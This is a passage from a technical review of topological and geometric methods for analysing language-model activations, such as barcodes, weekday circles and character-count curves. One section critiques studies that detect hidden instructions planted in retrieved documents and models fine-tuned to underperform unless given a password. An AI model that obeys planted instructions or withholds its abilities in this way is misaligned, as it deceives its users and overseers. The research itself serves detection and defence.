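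Malhotra and colleagues also found that the entropy of the $H_0$ bar lengths, which is highest when all bars are equally long, fell in the three base models and rose in Phi-3. They attribute this to Phi-3's earlier training to follow instructions, but it is the only such model in the study, so other differences could be responsible. The values after fine-tuning were also close to the maximum for 160 points, $\ln159\approx5.07$, which left them little room to vary. The value reported for the Gaussian cloud is about equal to this maximum. Each finite $H_0$ bar corresponds to a link of the minimum spanning tree, so the entropy reflects how evenly spaced the points are.

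The refusal rate for harmful prompts stayed at 2 to 3 per cent in the base models, even though their activations had changed, but rose to between 8 and 40 per cent in Phi-3. Refusal rate is a coarse measure of behaviour, however. When Malhotra and colleagues measured the models' next-token probabilities instead, the probabilities changed fastest at the same checkpoint as the topological peak in four of nine runs and one checkpoint later in the other five.

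## Predicting a model's inputs and errors from topological features

Barcodes are more convincing evidence if they predict something researchers can check, such as whether a prompt contains hidden instructions or whether an answer is correct. Several recent studies have tried this with language models.

The researchers first compute a barcode for each input, with its tokens as the points, or for each batch of inputs, with one activation per input. Barcodes vary in their number of bars, so standard classifiers can't use them directly. Researchers therefore convert each barcode into a fixed list of numbers, such as the mean bar length, the number of bars and the persistent entropy

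$$E=-\sum_i p_i\ln p_i,\qquad p_i=\frac{\ell_i}{\sum_j \ell_j},$$

where $\ell_i$ is the length of bar $i$. A classifier, often logistic regression, then learns to predict a label from these numbers.

High accuracy shows that the barcodes differ between the classes. To show that topology adds anything, the barcode features must also beat or improve a classifier that uses the raw activations or simple statistics of the same distances.

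### Clean and adversarial prompts

Fay and colleagues studied six models with 3.8 to 70 billion parameters, from the Phi-3, Mistral, Mixtral and Llama 3 families, under two adversarial conditions. In the first, a user's request comes with a retrieved document that contains a hidden instruction. Their dataset has more than 62,000 examples, either "poisoned" with such an instruction or "clean". For the second, they fine-tuned Mistral 7B and Llama 3 8B to answer badly unless the prompt contains a password.

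Each point was the activation of a prompt's last token at one layer. They drew 64 batches of 4,096 activations from each class and summarised each batch's $H_0$ and $H_1$ barcodes with 41 numbers. They dropped features that correlated strongly with one they had kept, which left four to nine at each layer of Mistral. Logistic regression trained on 70 per cent of the batches classified the rest perfectly at every layer they examined, in all six models.

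In poisoned batches, clusters generally merged at larger thresholds, and there were fewer loops, which lasted longer. Only the first change held in every model without exception. The number of loops increased at the last layer of Phi-3-mini and had no consistent trend in Llama 3 70B. Fay and colleagues call the pattern "topological compression", although the poisoned activations lie farther apart than the clean ones.

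Their results for Mistral don't support their claim that the pattern is consistent across both kinds of attack. At Mistral's last layer, hidden instructions made loops start about 14.7 later on average. In the password experiment, loops at the same layer started about 14.6 earlier when the model was answering badly than when the password unlocked its abilities. The classifier was perfect in both experiments but was trained separately for each. Training it on one attack and testing it on the other would show whether the two share a signature.

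### Comparison with linear probes

Fay and colleagues also trained three standard linear classifiers on 1,000 clean and 1,000 poisoned activations from Mistral. The table gives their accuracy in per cent.

| Layer | Linear discriminant analysis | Linear support vector machine | Logistic regression | Barcode features |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 99.5 | 88.8 | 87.0 | 100 |
| 8 | 100 | 100 | 99.5 | 100 |
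| 16, 24 and 32 | 100 | 100 | 100 | 100 |

They conclude that barcode features generally do better, particularly in early layers. However, the linear classifiers label a single activation, while the barcode classifier labels a batch of 4,096 activations from the same class, which is much easier. At layer 1, logistic regression is right 87 per cent of the time, so a majority vote over nine activations would be right 99.7 per cent of the time if the errors were independent. The barcode classifier also can't screen an individual prompt, as a defence against hidden instructions would usually need to.

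The training and test batches also share many activations. Drawing 64 batches of 4,096 takes 262,144 activations per class from a dataset of about 62,000 examples, so each activation appears in at least four batches on average. This overlap probably doesn't explain the perfect accuracy, since batches from two random halves of the same class should have very similar barcodes. But it makes the test weak evidence of accuracy on batches of new prompts.

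Linear discriminant analysis reached 99.5 per cent at layer 1, where the model has done very little processing. The wording or subject of the poisoned documents may therefore be enough to distinguish them from the clean ones, whether or not the model acts on the hidden instruction. Adding harmless text of the same length to the clean documents would help test this.

Fay and colleagues acknowledge that linear probes separate the two classes with high accuracy, but argue that topology, unlike probes, explains what distinguishes the representations geometrically. This is partly right, because the two methods detect different things. If the poisoned cloud were an exact copy of the clean one, moved to one side, a probe could separate them perfectly but their barcodes would be identical. If the clouds had the same centre but one were twice as wide, the barcodes would differ and a linear probe would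 do little better than chance. The barcodes therefore show that the clouds differ in shape, which a probe's accuracy can't.

But variance and average distance also describe a cloud's shape, so the comparison with probes doesn't show that homology is needed. Fay and colleagues don't try to interpret the loops, so their topological account describes poisoned activations as more spread out but doesn't explain why they are.

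### Spread or loops

In Mistral, the average threshold at which $H_0$ bars end was the most informative feature at every layer. Fay and colleagues warn that this doesn't make loops unimportant, because they had removed many loop features that correlated with this threshold. They are right, but the correlation means that the loop features may add little information beyond $H_0$.

The loop measurements mostly reflect distance. At Mistral's last layer, loops in poisoned batches started 14.7 later and ended 15.1 later, but lasted only 0.3 longer. The poisoned batches also had about 166 fewer loops. Overall scale can't explain this drop, but it could occur if the points spread over fewer directions, so it may not involve any meaningful ring. Training separate classifiers on $H_0$, on $H_1$, and on barcodes computed after dividing all distances by their average would show how much each contributes.

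A simple pairwise statistic shows a similar spread. Fay and colleagues measured how each prompt's activation changed from a baseline and calculated the average cosine distance between these changes. In deeper layers, the average was usually higher for poisoned prompts, so in most models their changes varied more in direction. The middle layers of Llama 3 70B showed the reverse.

The result most closely related to the models' behaviour uses principal components instead of homology. For each change in activation, Fay and colleagues took the 30 nearest neighbours and divided the variance outside their largest principal component by the variance along it. Compared with clean prompts, this ratio was higher in Llama 3's middle layers when the model carried out or ignored the hidden instruction, and lower when it refused. They chose 30 neighbours because that number gave the largest difference between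 clean and poisoned prompts, so the effect is probably exaggerated.

They also analysed each prompt individually, treating each neuron as a point whose coordinates were its activations in two consecutive layers. The points formed a two-dimensional cloud close to a diagonal line. They standardised the activations, so overall scale can't explain the results. In Mistral, total $H_1$ length was greater for clean prompts in early layers and for poisoned prompts after about layer 12. The same switch happened at about layer 15 in Llama 3 8B and never happened in Phi-3-mini. The difference disappeared when they shuffled the neurons, so it depends on how each neuron's activation changes from one layer to the next.

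This analysis uses the identity of each neuron, which the distances between inputs don't include. But a plain correlation might capture much of the same effect. When the activations in two layers correlate less strongly, the points scatter farther from the diagonal and have more room to form loops. Comparing the total $H_1$ length with that correlation would show whether the loops add any information.

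Fay and colleagues suggest using the variance of total $H_1$ length across all prompts to find informative layers without labels. Layers with higher variance tended to have a larger difference between clean and poisoned prompts, with a rank correlation of 0.78 in Mistral and 0.93 in Llama 3 8B. Part of this correlation is expected, because a difference of $\Delta$ between the averages of two equally large classes adds $\Delta^2/4$ to the variance of the combined set.

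### Ill-posed questions

Jiang and colleagues test barcode features on individual inputs and compare $H_0$ with $H_1$ directly. They treat the activations of a question's tokens at one layer as a point cloud and describe it with seven numbers. Three come from $H_0$: the mean bar length, the entropy, and the share of the total length in the five longest bars. The other four come from $H_1$: the total and longest bar lengths, both divided by the cloud's diameter, the entropy, and whether there is any loop.

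They used two datasets. AmbigQA pairs ambiguous questions with clear versions, and the task is to tell them apart. CLAMBER has one class of well-posed questions and eight classes of ill-posed ones, such as questions with an unclear word, a missing time or place, or contradictory examples in the prompt. They tested eight models with 8 to 70 billion parameters and repeated each test with five random splits of the data.

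They compared their features against prompting the models to classify the questions and against a probe on the activations of seven selected neurons. The table gives the macro-F1 score, out of 100, averaged across the eight models. This score penalises both false alarms and misses and gives every class equal weight.

| Method | AmbigQA | CLAMBER |
|---|---|---|
| $H_0$ features only | 78.6 | 36.5 |
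| $H_1$ features only | 66.7 | 25.3 |
| $H_0$ and $H_1$ features | 78.6 | 39.4 |
| Seven-neuron probe | 75.5 | 36.6 |
| Prompting with a few examples | 54.1 | 35.8 |

On AmbigQA, adding loops to $H_0$ did not improve the score, so all the predictive value came from the lengths of the links in the minimum spanning tree. On CLAMBER, adding loops improved the score for all eight models, by 1.0 to 4.5 points and by 2.9 points on average. Without loops, the topological features would have done no better on average than the seven neurons.

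This is the best evidence in these studies that loops help to predict something. The four loop features add information beyond three summaries of $H_0$, but other statistics of the distances might add as much. Replacing the loop features with four quantiles of the pairwise distances would test this directly. The comparison also slightly favours the combined features, because Jiang and colleagues kept the PCA settings from the combined version when they tested $H_0$ and $H_1$ separately.

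Topology beats the probe on average, but not in every model. On AmbigQA the probe did better in three of the eight models, including both Ministral models, where it led by 3.6 and 5.7 points. On CLAMBER, prompting the two Gemma models directly gave scores about seven or eight points higher than topology. Limiting the probe to seven neurons gives both classifiers the same number of inputs, but each topological feature draws on every coordinate of every token. Jiang and colleagues don't include a probe trained on all the activations, which would be a stronger baseline.

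They also don't test whether question length explains the result. The clear questions in AmbigQA are rewrites that resolve an ambiguity, often by adding details, so they are probably longer. A question with $T$ tokens has $T-1$ finite $H_0$ bars, so length alone affects the features. If all the bars were equally long, the five longest would make up 50 per cent of their total length for an 11-token question but 25 per cent for a 21-token question.

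Two patterns in the results fit this explanation. The topological score on AmbigQA was between 78.0 and 79.3 in every model, whereas the probe's ranged from 66.5 to 83.6. Similar scores across such different models suggest that the features reflect a property of the text, perhaps its length. On CLAMBER, the topological classifier recognised every question with contradictory examples in all eight models, and those prompts are probably unusually long because they include the examples. It recognised only 27 to 33 per cent of the well-posed questions. A classifier that used only the number of tokens would show how much of the performance comes from length.

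Jiang and colleagues also used the features to change how models respond. For each ambiguous question, their method finds two groups of questions with similar barcode features, those where the model asked for clarification or declined to answer and those it answered directly. It then adds the difference between the groups' average activations to the model's activations. On questions the models had originally handled badly, an average of 51 per cent of responses were acceptable, compared with 27 per cent for a method based on seven neurons.

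This method uses the barcode only to select examples, and the added vector is an ordinary difference of averages. The comparison method used one direction for all questions and changed only seven neurons, so the gain may come from choosing examples for each question or from changing more neurons. Comparing the method with a version that selects examples by the similarity of their average activations would isolate the contribution of topology. The test also covered only ambiguous questions, so it doesn't show how often the method makes a model ask for clarification when a question is already clear.

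### The quality of written reasoning

In *The Shape of Reasoning*, Tan, Lee and colleagues (2025) apply topology to reasoning traces, the step-by-step text that a model writes before its answer. They report that topological features predicted the quality of these traces substantially better than standard graph metrics, which measure how the steps connect. They suggest that a small, stable set of these features could serve as a training signal for reasoning models. Beating graph metrics is a weaker result than beating trace length or the average distance between steps, because both may also be related to quality.

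Li, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *Understanding Chain-of-Thought in Large Language Models via Topological Data Analysis*, provide some evidence that length matters. They compared three ways of prompting GPT-3.5-turbo and GPT-4o-mini. Chain of thought produces a single sequence of steps, tree of thoughts explores several branches, and graph of thoughts also allows branches to merge. A pre-trained language model converted each step into a vector, so the vectors represent the written text rather than the activations of the model that solved the problem.

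Methods with more loops were more accurate on all three datasets, which cover school mathematics (GSM8K), competition mathematics (MATH) and general knowledge (MMLU):

| Method | Accuracy (GSM8K / MATH / MMLU) | Average number of loops (GSM8K / MATH / MMLU) |
|---|---|---|
| Chain of thought | 67.0% / 47.5% / 52.9% | 0.08 / 0.12 / 0.04 |
| Tree of thoughts | 75.5% / 61.7% / 54.1% | 0.27 / 0.25 / 0.28 |
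| Graph of thoughts | 79.0% / 65.7% / 57.9% | 0.70 / 0.56 / 0.93 |

The loops may reflect how Li and colleagues constructed the points. Before computing the barcodes, they adjusted each step's vector to encode its position, using a different formula for each method. For graph of thoughts, the formula used the connections between steps, so a cycle in the graph could produce a loop regardless of the steps' content. Methods that explore more also produce more steps, which gives loops more chances to form.

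Within each method, accuracy was also positively correlated with the number of loops when Li and colleagues included everything the model had explored, but negatively correlated when they included only the path to the final answer. Accuracy was correlated in the same way with the number of tokens and the time taken, and they conclude that these two simpler measures predict accuracy better than loop measures alone.

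## Curved concept representations in language models and experiments that alter them

The loops in those prediction tests had no agreed meaning. Weekdays and months, however, repeat in a known order, so researchers can expect their activations to form a ring. They can check whether the activations follow that order, then move an activation from one day to another and see whether the model's answer changes.

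### Circles for weekdays and months

In *Not All Language Model Features Are One-Dimensionally Linear*, Engels, Michaud and colleagues (2024) found such rings using sparse autoencoders. Sparse autoencoders are networks trained to rewrite each activation as a sum of a few directions from a large learned dictionary. Researchers call these directions features and often interpret them one at a time, as if each stood for one concept. Engels and colleagues instead looked for groups of features that together describe something with two or more dimensions.

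They calculated the cosine similarity between every two features, linked the pairs above a threshold, and treated each connected set as a cluster. They also tried a more elaborate clustering method. For each cluster, they rebuilt the activations from its features alone, then plotted these rebuilt activations on their principal components and looked for shapes. In GPT-2, a small early language model, three clusters showed the days of the week, the months and the years of the twentieth century in order around circles. Mistral 7B had similar circles for days and months.

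The search therefore begins with a pairwise measure, although it compares features rather than inputs. It then groups the features into connected sets at one threshold, the same sets that $H_0$ describes at that threshold. Linking neighbours can put a whole ring in one cluster even when its opposite sides are dissimilar. For example, seven directions evenly spaced in a plane have a cosine of 0.62 with their neighbours and −0.90 with the farthest directions, so any threshold below 0.62 puts all seven in one cluster.

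Engels and colleagues also wanted to rule out two-dimensional clouds that are really two simpler features combined. One of their scores measures how far the two coordinates depend on each other under the most favourable rotation:

$$S(f)=\min I(a;b).$$

Here $a$ and $b$ are the coordinates after rotation, and $I$ is their mutual information, which is zero if they are independent. The other score is the largest share of points that fit in a narrow straight band. This share is high when the cloud mixes features that never occur together. Neither score involves counting holes. Among 1,000 GPT-2 clusters, the days ranked 9th, the months 28th and the years 15th in a combined ranking.

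The circles usually appeared in the second and third principal components. The first component reflected how strongly the features were active, which also set a point's distance from the centre of the circle. Engels and colleagues therefore describe the full shape as a cone.

### Moving an activation from one day to another

To test whether models use the circles, Engels and colleagues gave them prompts such as "Two days from Monday is". Llama 3 8B answered 29 of 49 weekday questions and 143 of 144 month questions correctly, and Mistral 7B answered 31 and 125. GPT-2 also had the circles but answered only 8 and 10 correctly.

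For the token that names the day, they took the five largest principal components and fitted a linear map from them to a circle, with day $\alpha$ at

$$\big(\cos(2\pi\alpha/7),\ \sin(2\pi\alpha/7)\big).$$

They then moved the activation to another day's position on the circle and set everything outside that plane to its average over all prompts. In early layers, this shifted the answer almost as much as replacing the whole activation with one from a prompt about the other day. The effect faded after the model had copied the day to the final token, around layers 15 to 17. In Mistral, they also tried positions inside and outside the circle, and the answer depended mainly on the position's angle.

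This is strong evidence that the models read the day from a plane, but weaker evidence that they depend on the days being in calendar order. The averages for seven days differ along at most six dimensions. If the five components cover five of those, a linear map could reproduce about five-sixths of the variance of a circle even if its days were in random order. Repeating the intervention with a shuffled circle would test whether the order matters.

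A plane taken from the autoencoder's weekday cluster is less open to this objection, because two dimensions leave less freedom to fit an arbitrary order. The experiments measured the difference between the original and target answers' logits, where a more negative value means a stronger shift towards the target. In layer 8 of Mistral, moving the day within the plane changed this difference to −2.01, compared with −2.58 for the fitted map. When the plane and map from layer 8 were used in layer 6, the plane gave −2.32 and the map gave 0.03.

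### Arithmetic that does not follow the calendar

A model can represent months as points on a circle without moving around that circle to add them. In *Arithmetic in the Wild*, Feucht, Haklay and colleagues (2026) traced how Llama-3.1-8B answers questions such as which month comes six months after August. They found the circle of months at the word "August". But the model combines August with six at the final token in layer 18, and they could not reliably find a circle for the answer at that token until layers 22 to 25.

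They propose that the model treats August as 8, adds 6 to get 14, and then converts 14 to February. To test this, they found a small subspace that carried the answer and transplanted its contents between prompts. Transplanting from "6+8=" into a question about months tended to produce February. Across months, weekdays and hours, at least 40 per cent of such transplants gave the predicted answer. Transplanting from a question about six months after August into an ordinary addition prompt produced 14, or sometimes 114. More than 60 per cent of the transplants from months gave the predicted sum, counting answers that were exactly 100 too high.

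The reverse transplants are the strongest evidence against calendar arithmetic. Sums of 3 and 15 both correspond to March and would share a position on a circle of months, yet their transplants produced different numbers. Even when the model had output the wrong month, 63 per cent of the transplants showed that it had computed the right sum.

The model uses circles for the addition, but their periods include 2, 5 and 10, which suit decimal numbers. Feucht and colleagues identified 28 feedforward neurons in layer 18, about 0.2 per cent of the layer's total, that write to these circles. Setting them to zero cut accuracy on ordinary addition from 95 to 24 per cent, while setting all the layer's other feedforward neurons to zero cut it only to 86 per cent. Small networks trained only on modular addition, by contrast, use circles that match the modulus.

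These results are consistent with the interventions by Engels and colleagues, which changed the day at the input token in early layers. Together they suggest that the model uses the circle to identify the day or month it has read, and a different structure to do the addition. However, Feucht and colleagues studied one model, and Engels and colleagues intervened on two others.

### Seven positions or a continuous ring

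If the weekday curve is continuous, a point between Monday and Tuesday should represent something intermediate. *Manifold Steering Reveals the Shared Geometry of Neural Network Representation and Behavior* (2026) reports that distances along a curve fitted to activations match the distances between the outputs those activations produce.

Gupta, Fruengel and Heimersheim (2026), in *Spokes, not a Ring*, tested whether Llama-3.1-8B represents the days of the week as a continuous concept. They drew a smooth closed curve through the average activations for the seven days and moved activations along it at constant speed. In layer 28, close to the output, this changed the model's predictions smoothly. In layer 2, the predictions barely changed near each day's average and changed quickly in between. The smoothness in layer 28 is weak evidence of a continuous concept, because changes made so late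 pass almost directly to the output.

Gupta and colleagues found little evidence that the space between weekdays on the ring represents time of day. Engels and colleagues had found that "very early" and "very late" moved a day's activation towards the previous and next day. Gupta and colleagues reproduced this shift, but clock times moved activations by at most 6.3°, while neighbouring days were 44° to 60° apart. Phrases unrelated to time, such as "very rainy", caused shifts of similar size. Moving an activation halfway to the next day changed the model's predicted time by less than 0.02 hours. An equally large change in a direction outside the ring, taken from the difference between late and early times, moved the prediction by one to two hours.

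Prompts that expressed uncertainty about the day, such as "Usually on Monday, sometimes on Tuesday", moved activations towards the centre along one day's spoke rather than around the ring, so they also left the gaps between days empty.

Gupta and colleagues took excerpts of natural web text that ended in a weekday and made six copies of each, one for each of the other days. Uncorrected activations for the same day were scattered by 0.65 times the radius of the ring. Most of this scatter came from the preceding words, which shifted the activations for all seven days in the same way. Removing this shift reduced the scatter to 0.23 times the radius and left seven separate clusters. Homology applied to the uncorrected activations might therefore miss the ring.

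A barcode can help distinguish seven separate positions from a continuous ring, but only by where the bar starts. Seven evenly spaced points on a circle of radius 1 have a loop from 0.87 to 1.95, and seven tight clusters give nearly the same bar. When points are packed densely around the circle, the loop starts near 0. Simpler methods already recover the order of the days. For example, the shortest closed route through the seven average activations follows calendar order, and it depends only on pairwise distances.

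Weekdays are discrete, so these results may not extend to colours or temperatures. Gupta and colleagues also caution that much of the step-like pattern comes from weekday names in the output, although a weaker pattern remains without them.

### Counting characters along a twisting curve

Character counts form a longer sequence that does not cycle, so there is no reason to expect their representation to form a ring. *When Models Manipulate Manifolds* (Gurnee, Ameisen and colleagues, 2026) studies how Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Haiku decides where to break lines in text of fixed width. Because the model receives tokens rather than letters, it must estimate how many characters the current line contains. It must also compare this estimate with the length of earlier lines and judge whether the next word fits.

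The researchers wrapped prose at widths from 15 to 150 characters and averaged the layer 2 activations for each count of characters so far in the line, from 1 to 150. The averages formed a twisting curve, and six principal components held 95 per cent of their variance. A linear probe could already predict the count after layer 1, with an $R^2$ of 0.985. A linear probe could do this even if the counts lay on a curve, just as height gives a position on a spiral staircase because it rises steadily along the stairs.

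Ten features from a learned dictionary covered the curve in overlapping stretches. For example, one was active at about 35 to 55 characters and another at about 45 to 65. The stretches became wider at higher counts. Usually two features were active at once, and their relative strengths gave a position between them, so the ten could closely reproduce all 150 averages.

Gurnee and colleagues explain the twists as a compromise between vector length and number of dimensions. Placing 150 counts on a straight line would require very long vectors to keep neighbours distinguishable, while giving each count its own direction would use 150 dimensions. A curve keeps neighbours apart with shorter vectors and only a few dimensions. Because the curve bends back, the cosine similarity between two counts falls as the difference between them grows, then rises again. This pattern is visible in a table of pairwise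 similarities.

Attention heads, the components that move information between tokens, use the curve to estimate the space left. A head applies one linear map to the current token and another to earlier tokens, then attends most where the results align. In a simplified two-dimensional version, count $i$ lies at angle $i\theta$ and line width $k$ at angle $k\theta$. Rotating the count forward by $\varepsilon$ steps gives a similarity of

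$$\cos\big((k-i-\varepsilon)\theta\big),$$

which is highest when $\varepsilon$ characters remain. The same rotation works for every line width. With one dimension, a linear map could only rescale the count, and its product with the width would have no peak near the end of the line.

The real heads behaved much like this. Before the head applied its maps, the vectors for counts and widths had a cosine similarity of at most about 0.25. Afterwards, the similarity was close to 1 when the count was slightly below the width. Several heads used different offsets, because a single head could not distinguish 5 remaining characters from 17. Their combined output formed a curve that separated all the relevant values.

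In its later layers, the model represented the space left on the line and the length of the next word in nearly perpendicular subspaces, so a flat boundary could separate words that fit from words that don't. On real text, this boundary predicted line breaks with an AUC of 0.91, where 1 is perfect and 0.5 is chance.

Gurnee and colleagues then removed the six-dimensional count subspace, which greatly increased the model's error only when the next token was a line break. In a more precise test, they used a prompt whose last line had 42 characters and no room for the next word, "aluminum". In three early layers, at the last two tokens, they subtracted the average activation for the true count and added the average for a different count. Changing only the six dimensions was enough to alter whether the model broke the line. Replacing the estimate of characters remaining had a similar effect.

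These replacements are better evidence for the curve than removing the subspace, because they move the activation to another position on the curve and change the answer to match. The proposed mechanism also led to a correct prediction about the effect of inserting text. The string "@@" marks positions in records of code changes, and some counting heads attend to it there. Inserting it into the prompt without changing the line length drew those heads away from the previous line break and disrupted the model's prediction. Most of the 180 two-character strings tested had only a moderate effect.

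Persistent homology would reveal little of this, because an open curve has the same Betti numbers as a solid blob. It can also produce a misleading loop if the curve bends back far enough. For example, an arc covering 300° of a circle of radius 1 is open, but its ends are only 1 apart, so a dense sample has a loop at distance thresholds from 1 to 1.73. Gurnee and colleagues found the curve using learned features, principal components and similarity tables.

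### Fitting named shapes to numbers

If homology can't distinguish a line from a helix, one can instead fit both and compare the fits. Kumar, Prasad and colleagues did this in *Linear Probes to Bayesian Manifolds* (2026) for three language models (Pythia 6.9B, GPT-J 6B and Llama 3.1 8B) adding or multiplying numbers below 100. They analysed 108 quantities, such as operands, digits and carries, using activations at the equals sign just before the answer.

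Each candidate shape is a formula that assigns coordinates to a value $v$. The candidates included a line, a circle, a helix and a torus. Another was the ribbon, a helix whose radius changes with the value:

$$\phi(v)=\big(v,\ \cos\omega v,\ \sin\omega v,\ v\cos\omega v,\ v\sin\omega v\big).$$

A linear map then rotates, stretches or flattens the shape to fit the activations. Kumar and colleagues scored each fit by its marginal likelihood, which rewards accuracy and penalises unused flexibility. They accepted a shape only if it scored clearly higher than a smooth cubic curve with no repeating parts.

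They also tested three further claims for each combination of model, task, layer, quantity and preprocessing:

| Claim | Result |
|---|---|
| The quantity is readable from the activations | 1,445 of 1,620 cases without preprocessing |
| A named shape fits best | ribbon in 1,208 and torus in 230 of 1,457 cases |
| The shape belongs to that quantity | 253 of 1,330 cases |
| Removing the shape's directions affects the answer | about 42% of 1,330 cases |
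| All four claims, by the strictest criteria | 46 of 1,330 cases |

All 338 of the best-supported comparisons favoured a ribbon or a torus. This refines earlier reports of circles and helices, because the ribbon includes both as special cases. With thousands of arithmetic problems, even a small but consistent change in radius can produce overwhelming statistical support for the ribbon. The "torus" is a curve built from two repeating patterns, and for a digit it consists of only ten points, so finding one doesn't imply the two loops and the void of a full torus surface.

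To test whether a shape belonged to a quantity or was inherited from a related one, Kumar and colleagues removed the directions of related quantities and fitted the shapes again. In $23\times17=391$, for example, the last digit of the answer depends only on $3\times7=21$, so its apparent shape could come from the representation of 21. By their criterion, it did in all 30 cases tested. Removing the directions of inherited shapes still affected the answer about as often as removing those of shapes that belonged to the quantity (42 per cent compared with 41).

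On average, removing all the directions that carried a quantity lowered accuracy by 12.6 percentage points, while removing only the directions of the fitted curve, at most five, lowered it by 7.7. This shows that the directions matter, but not that the model uses the order of values along the curve, because removing them would lower accuracy just as much if the values were in a scrambled order. A more direct test would be to move activations from one value to another along the fitted curve, as Gurnee and colleagues did with character counts.

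### Searching for rings automatically

PersLens, a project described in *Finding Multidimensional Feature Manifolds Using Persistent Homology*, tried to find rings without the list of candidate shapes or the known quantity that shape fitting requires. It followed the method of Engels and colleagues through the reconstruction of activations, then used persistent homology instead of visual inspection. It reduced each cluster's reconstructions to 20 principal components and gave high scores to point clouds with one dominant loop. One score compared the length of the loop's persistence bar with the cloud's diameter, and the other used the ratio of the bar's end to its start.

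The search didn't recover the circles for days, months or years. One high-scoring cluster contained mostly the starts of truncated texts, many beginning with the letter "E". Another cluster, related to time, mixed commas in dates with numbers from legal citations. The project described its results as "underwhelming".

Its $p$-values are also weak evidence of rings. They compare each cluster's score with those of other clusters, so about 5 per cent of clusters should have $p$-values below 0.05 even if none contains a ring. A Gaussian cloud matched to each cluster would be a better comparison.

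According to the project, the failure may have come from sampling too little text (one million tokens) or from using an already trained autoencoder. The second explanation is doubtful, because Engels and colleagues found their GPT-2 circles with autoencoders that someone else had trained. The cone they described might also explain the failure. If weakly active tokens fill in the cone's tip, the surface has no hole, because a ring around it can slide to the tip and shrink to a point. Keeping 20 components retains the direction in which the ring can shrink. Rescaling every reconstruction to the same length would remove this problem.

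Even with better data, the method couldn't find open curves like the one for character counts. Its scores would also still favour a single loop, so a shape with several prominent loops could rank low.

### Whether autoencoders keep a curve whole

Both searches also depend on the autoencoder representing a curve with a recognisable group of features. *Do Sparse Autoencoders Capture Concept Manifolds?* (Bhalla, Fel and colleagues, 2026) distinguishes three ways an autoencoder can represent a curve. In compact capture, a few features act as shared coordinates for the whole curve. In shattering, different features cover separate stretches. In dilution, many features cover overlapping stretches, and no small group describes the whole.

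In an initial experiment, autoencoders were trained on mixtures of 48 artificial shapes, including circles, spheres, tori and helices. They captured the shapes compactly most often when about four features were active at once. The shapes shattered when fewer features were active and became diluted when more were.

They then tested five kinds of autoencoder on layer 19 of Llama-3.1-8B and found dilution. Reconstructions of a concept kept improving as they added features, well beyond the number of dimensions the concept occupied. When the concept was calendar years, some features responded to the last digit, becoming active every ten years, while others responded to the decade. *Can SAEs Capture Neural Geometry?*, an account by Goodfire, the company behind the study, gives the example of temperature, with one feature for cold weather and another for extreme heat. The combined reconstruction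 still contains the curve, but a researcher who reads one feature at a time would miss it.

Dilution also makes it harder to choose which features to group. Bhalla and colleagues compared five measures on nine features, three each for colours, days and temperature. Cosine similarity, the starting point for Engels and colleagues, failed to separate the three concepts. Two measures based on which features are active together did much better: the probability that one feature is active given that another is, and an Ising model, which estimates the direct link between two features after accounting for the rest.

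The earlier circles could still be real. Three features evenly spaced around a circle have a cosine of −0.5 with one another, so a test with only three per concept leaves out the close neighbours that would link a full ring. In a larger search, the Ising method recovered known structures for temperature, colours and political bias, and found a new one for the degree of measurement error in scientific text. Bhalla and colleagues nevertheless call this kind of recovery unreliable, because many features respond to more than one concept. The Ising model also estimates all its links jointly, but each link still connects only two features.

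## Measures defined on three or more points or units

The searches for curves in language models began with links between pairs of features, but other measures begin with groups of three or more points or units. Some describe points, such as the volume that three vectors span, and others describe units, such as the information that three neurons carry together but no pair of them carries. Unlike distances between points, measures on units depend on which neuron carries which signal.

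### The volume spanned by three vectors

Three vectors of length 1 that start at the origin form the edges of a slanted box. If the cosines of the three angles between them are $a$, $b$ and $c$, the squared volume of the box is

$$V^2=1+2abc-a^2-b^2-c^2.$$

The squared volume of the parallelepiped spanned by three or more vectors is the determinant of their Gram matrix, the table of their inner products.

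| Cosines | Average cosine | Squared volume |
|---|---|---|
| 0.9, 0.9, 0.9 | 0.9 | 0.028 |
| 0.5, 0.5, 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.5 |
| 0.5, 0.5, −0.5 | 0.17 | 0 |
| 0, 0, 0 | 0 | 1 |

With cosines of 0.5, 0.5 and −0.5, the vectors lie in one plane at −60°, 0° and 60°, so the box has zero volume. Only the term $2abc$ distinguishes this case from three cosines of 0.5. A score that adds up a separate contribution from each pair can't contain such a term, so the volume goes beyond such a score, although it depends only on the pairwise cosines.

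*Gramian Multimodal Representation Learning and Alignment* (Cicchetti, Grassucci et al., 2024) uses the volume to train a model that represents text, video and audio in one space. Earlier models usually use cosine similarity to align each modality with a single anchor, often text. A clip's video and audio may then both resemble its caption without resembling each other. The new method instead trains the model so that the vectors of a matching caption, video and soundtrack span a small volume, and those of a mismatched set span a larger one.

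Cicchetti and colleagues further trained an existing model, VAST, on 150,000 clips. On MSR-VTT, a collection of captioned videos they didn't use in this training, the new model ranked the right video first for 54.2 per cent of captions, compared with 49.3 per cent for VAST. It reached 52.8 per cent when it compared only the caption and the video, in which case the volume is the sine of the angle between the two vectors. Most of the gain therefore didn't require a three-way comparison at test time. It could have come from the three-way training or from the additional training alone.

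Models trained from scratch allow a fairer comparison. The table gives the percentage of searches in which the right item came first.

| Training method | MSR-VTT: text to video | MSR-VTT: video to text | ActivityNet: text to video | ActivityNet: video to text |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cosines of text with video and text with audio | 36.4 | 36.7 | 23.6 | 21.3 |
| Volume of all three | 38.0 | 41.2 | 30.0 | 30.0 |

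The volume did better than the pairwise method throughout, but the pairwise method never compared audio with video. *RE-TRIANGLE* (2026), which re-tests a related method based on the area of a triangle, identifies the same omission in conventional training. Adding the audio-video cosine to the pairwise method would show whether the gain comes from measuring three vectors jointly or just from including the third pair.

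A small volume also doesn't guarantee alignment. Three vectors with pairwise cosines of 0.9 span a larger volume than three with pairwise cosines of 0.5, 0.5 and −0.5. Two opposite vectors span no area, although Cicchetti and colleagues write that a large volume may indicate opposite vectors. *Principled Multimodal Representation Learning* (2025) explains that the volume vanishes as soon as the vectors' span loses one dimension, whereas full alignment requires them all to lie along one line. The area of the triangle between the vectors' tips has a similar flaw. In an example from *DynaFLIP* (2026), a paper on robot perception, the area shrinks to zero as a third vector moves towards one of two opposite vectors, although those two stay as far apart as possible.

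On MSR-VTT, the distance between the average video vector and the average audio vector was 0.96 in VAST and 1.17 after training to minimise the volume. Matching clips could still have moved closer together, but the increase is hard to reconcile with the claim that minimising the volume guarantees that the modalities converge. Cicchetti and colleagues also report a correlation of 0.92 between low volume and retrieval accuracy, but it covers only three models, some of them both before and after fine-tuning, and one of the three was trained to minimise the volume.

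### Parallelograms of concepts

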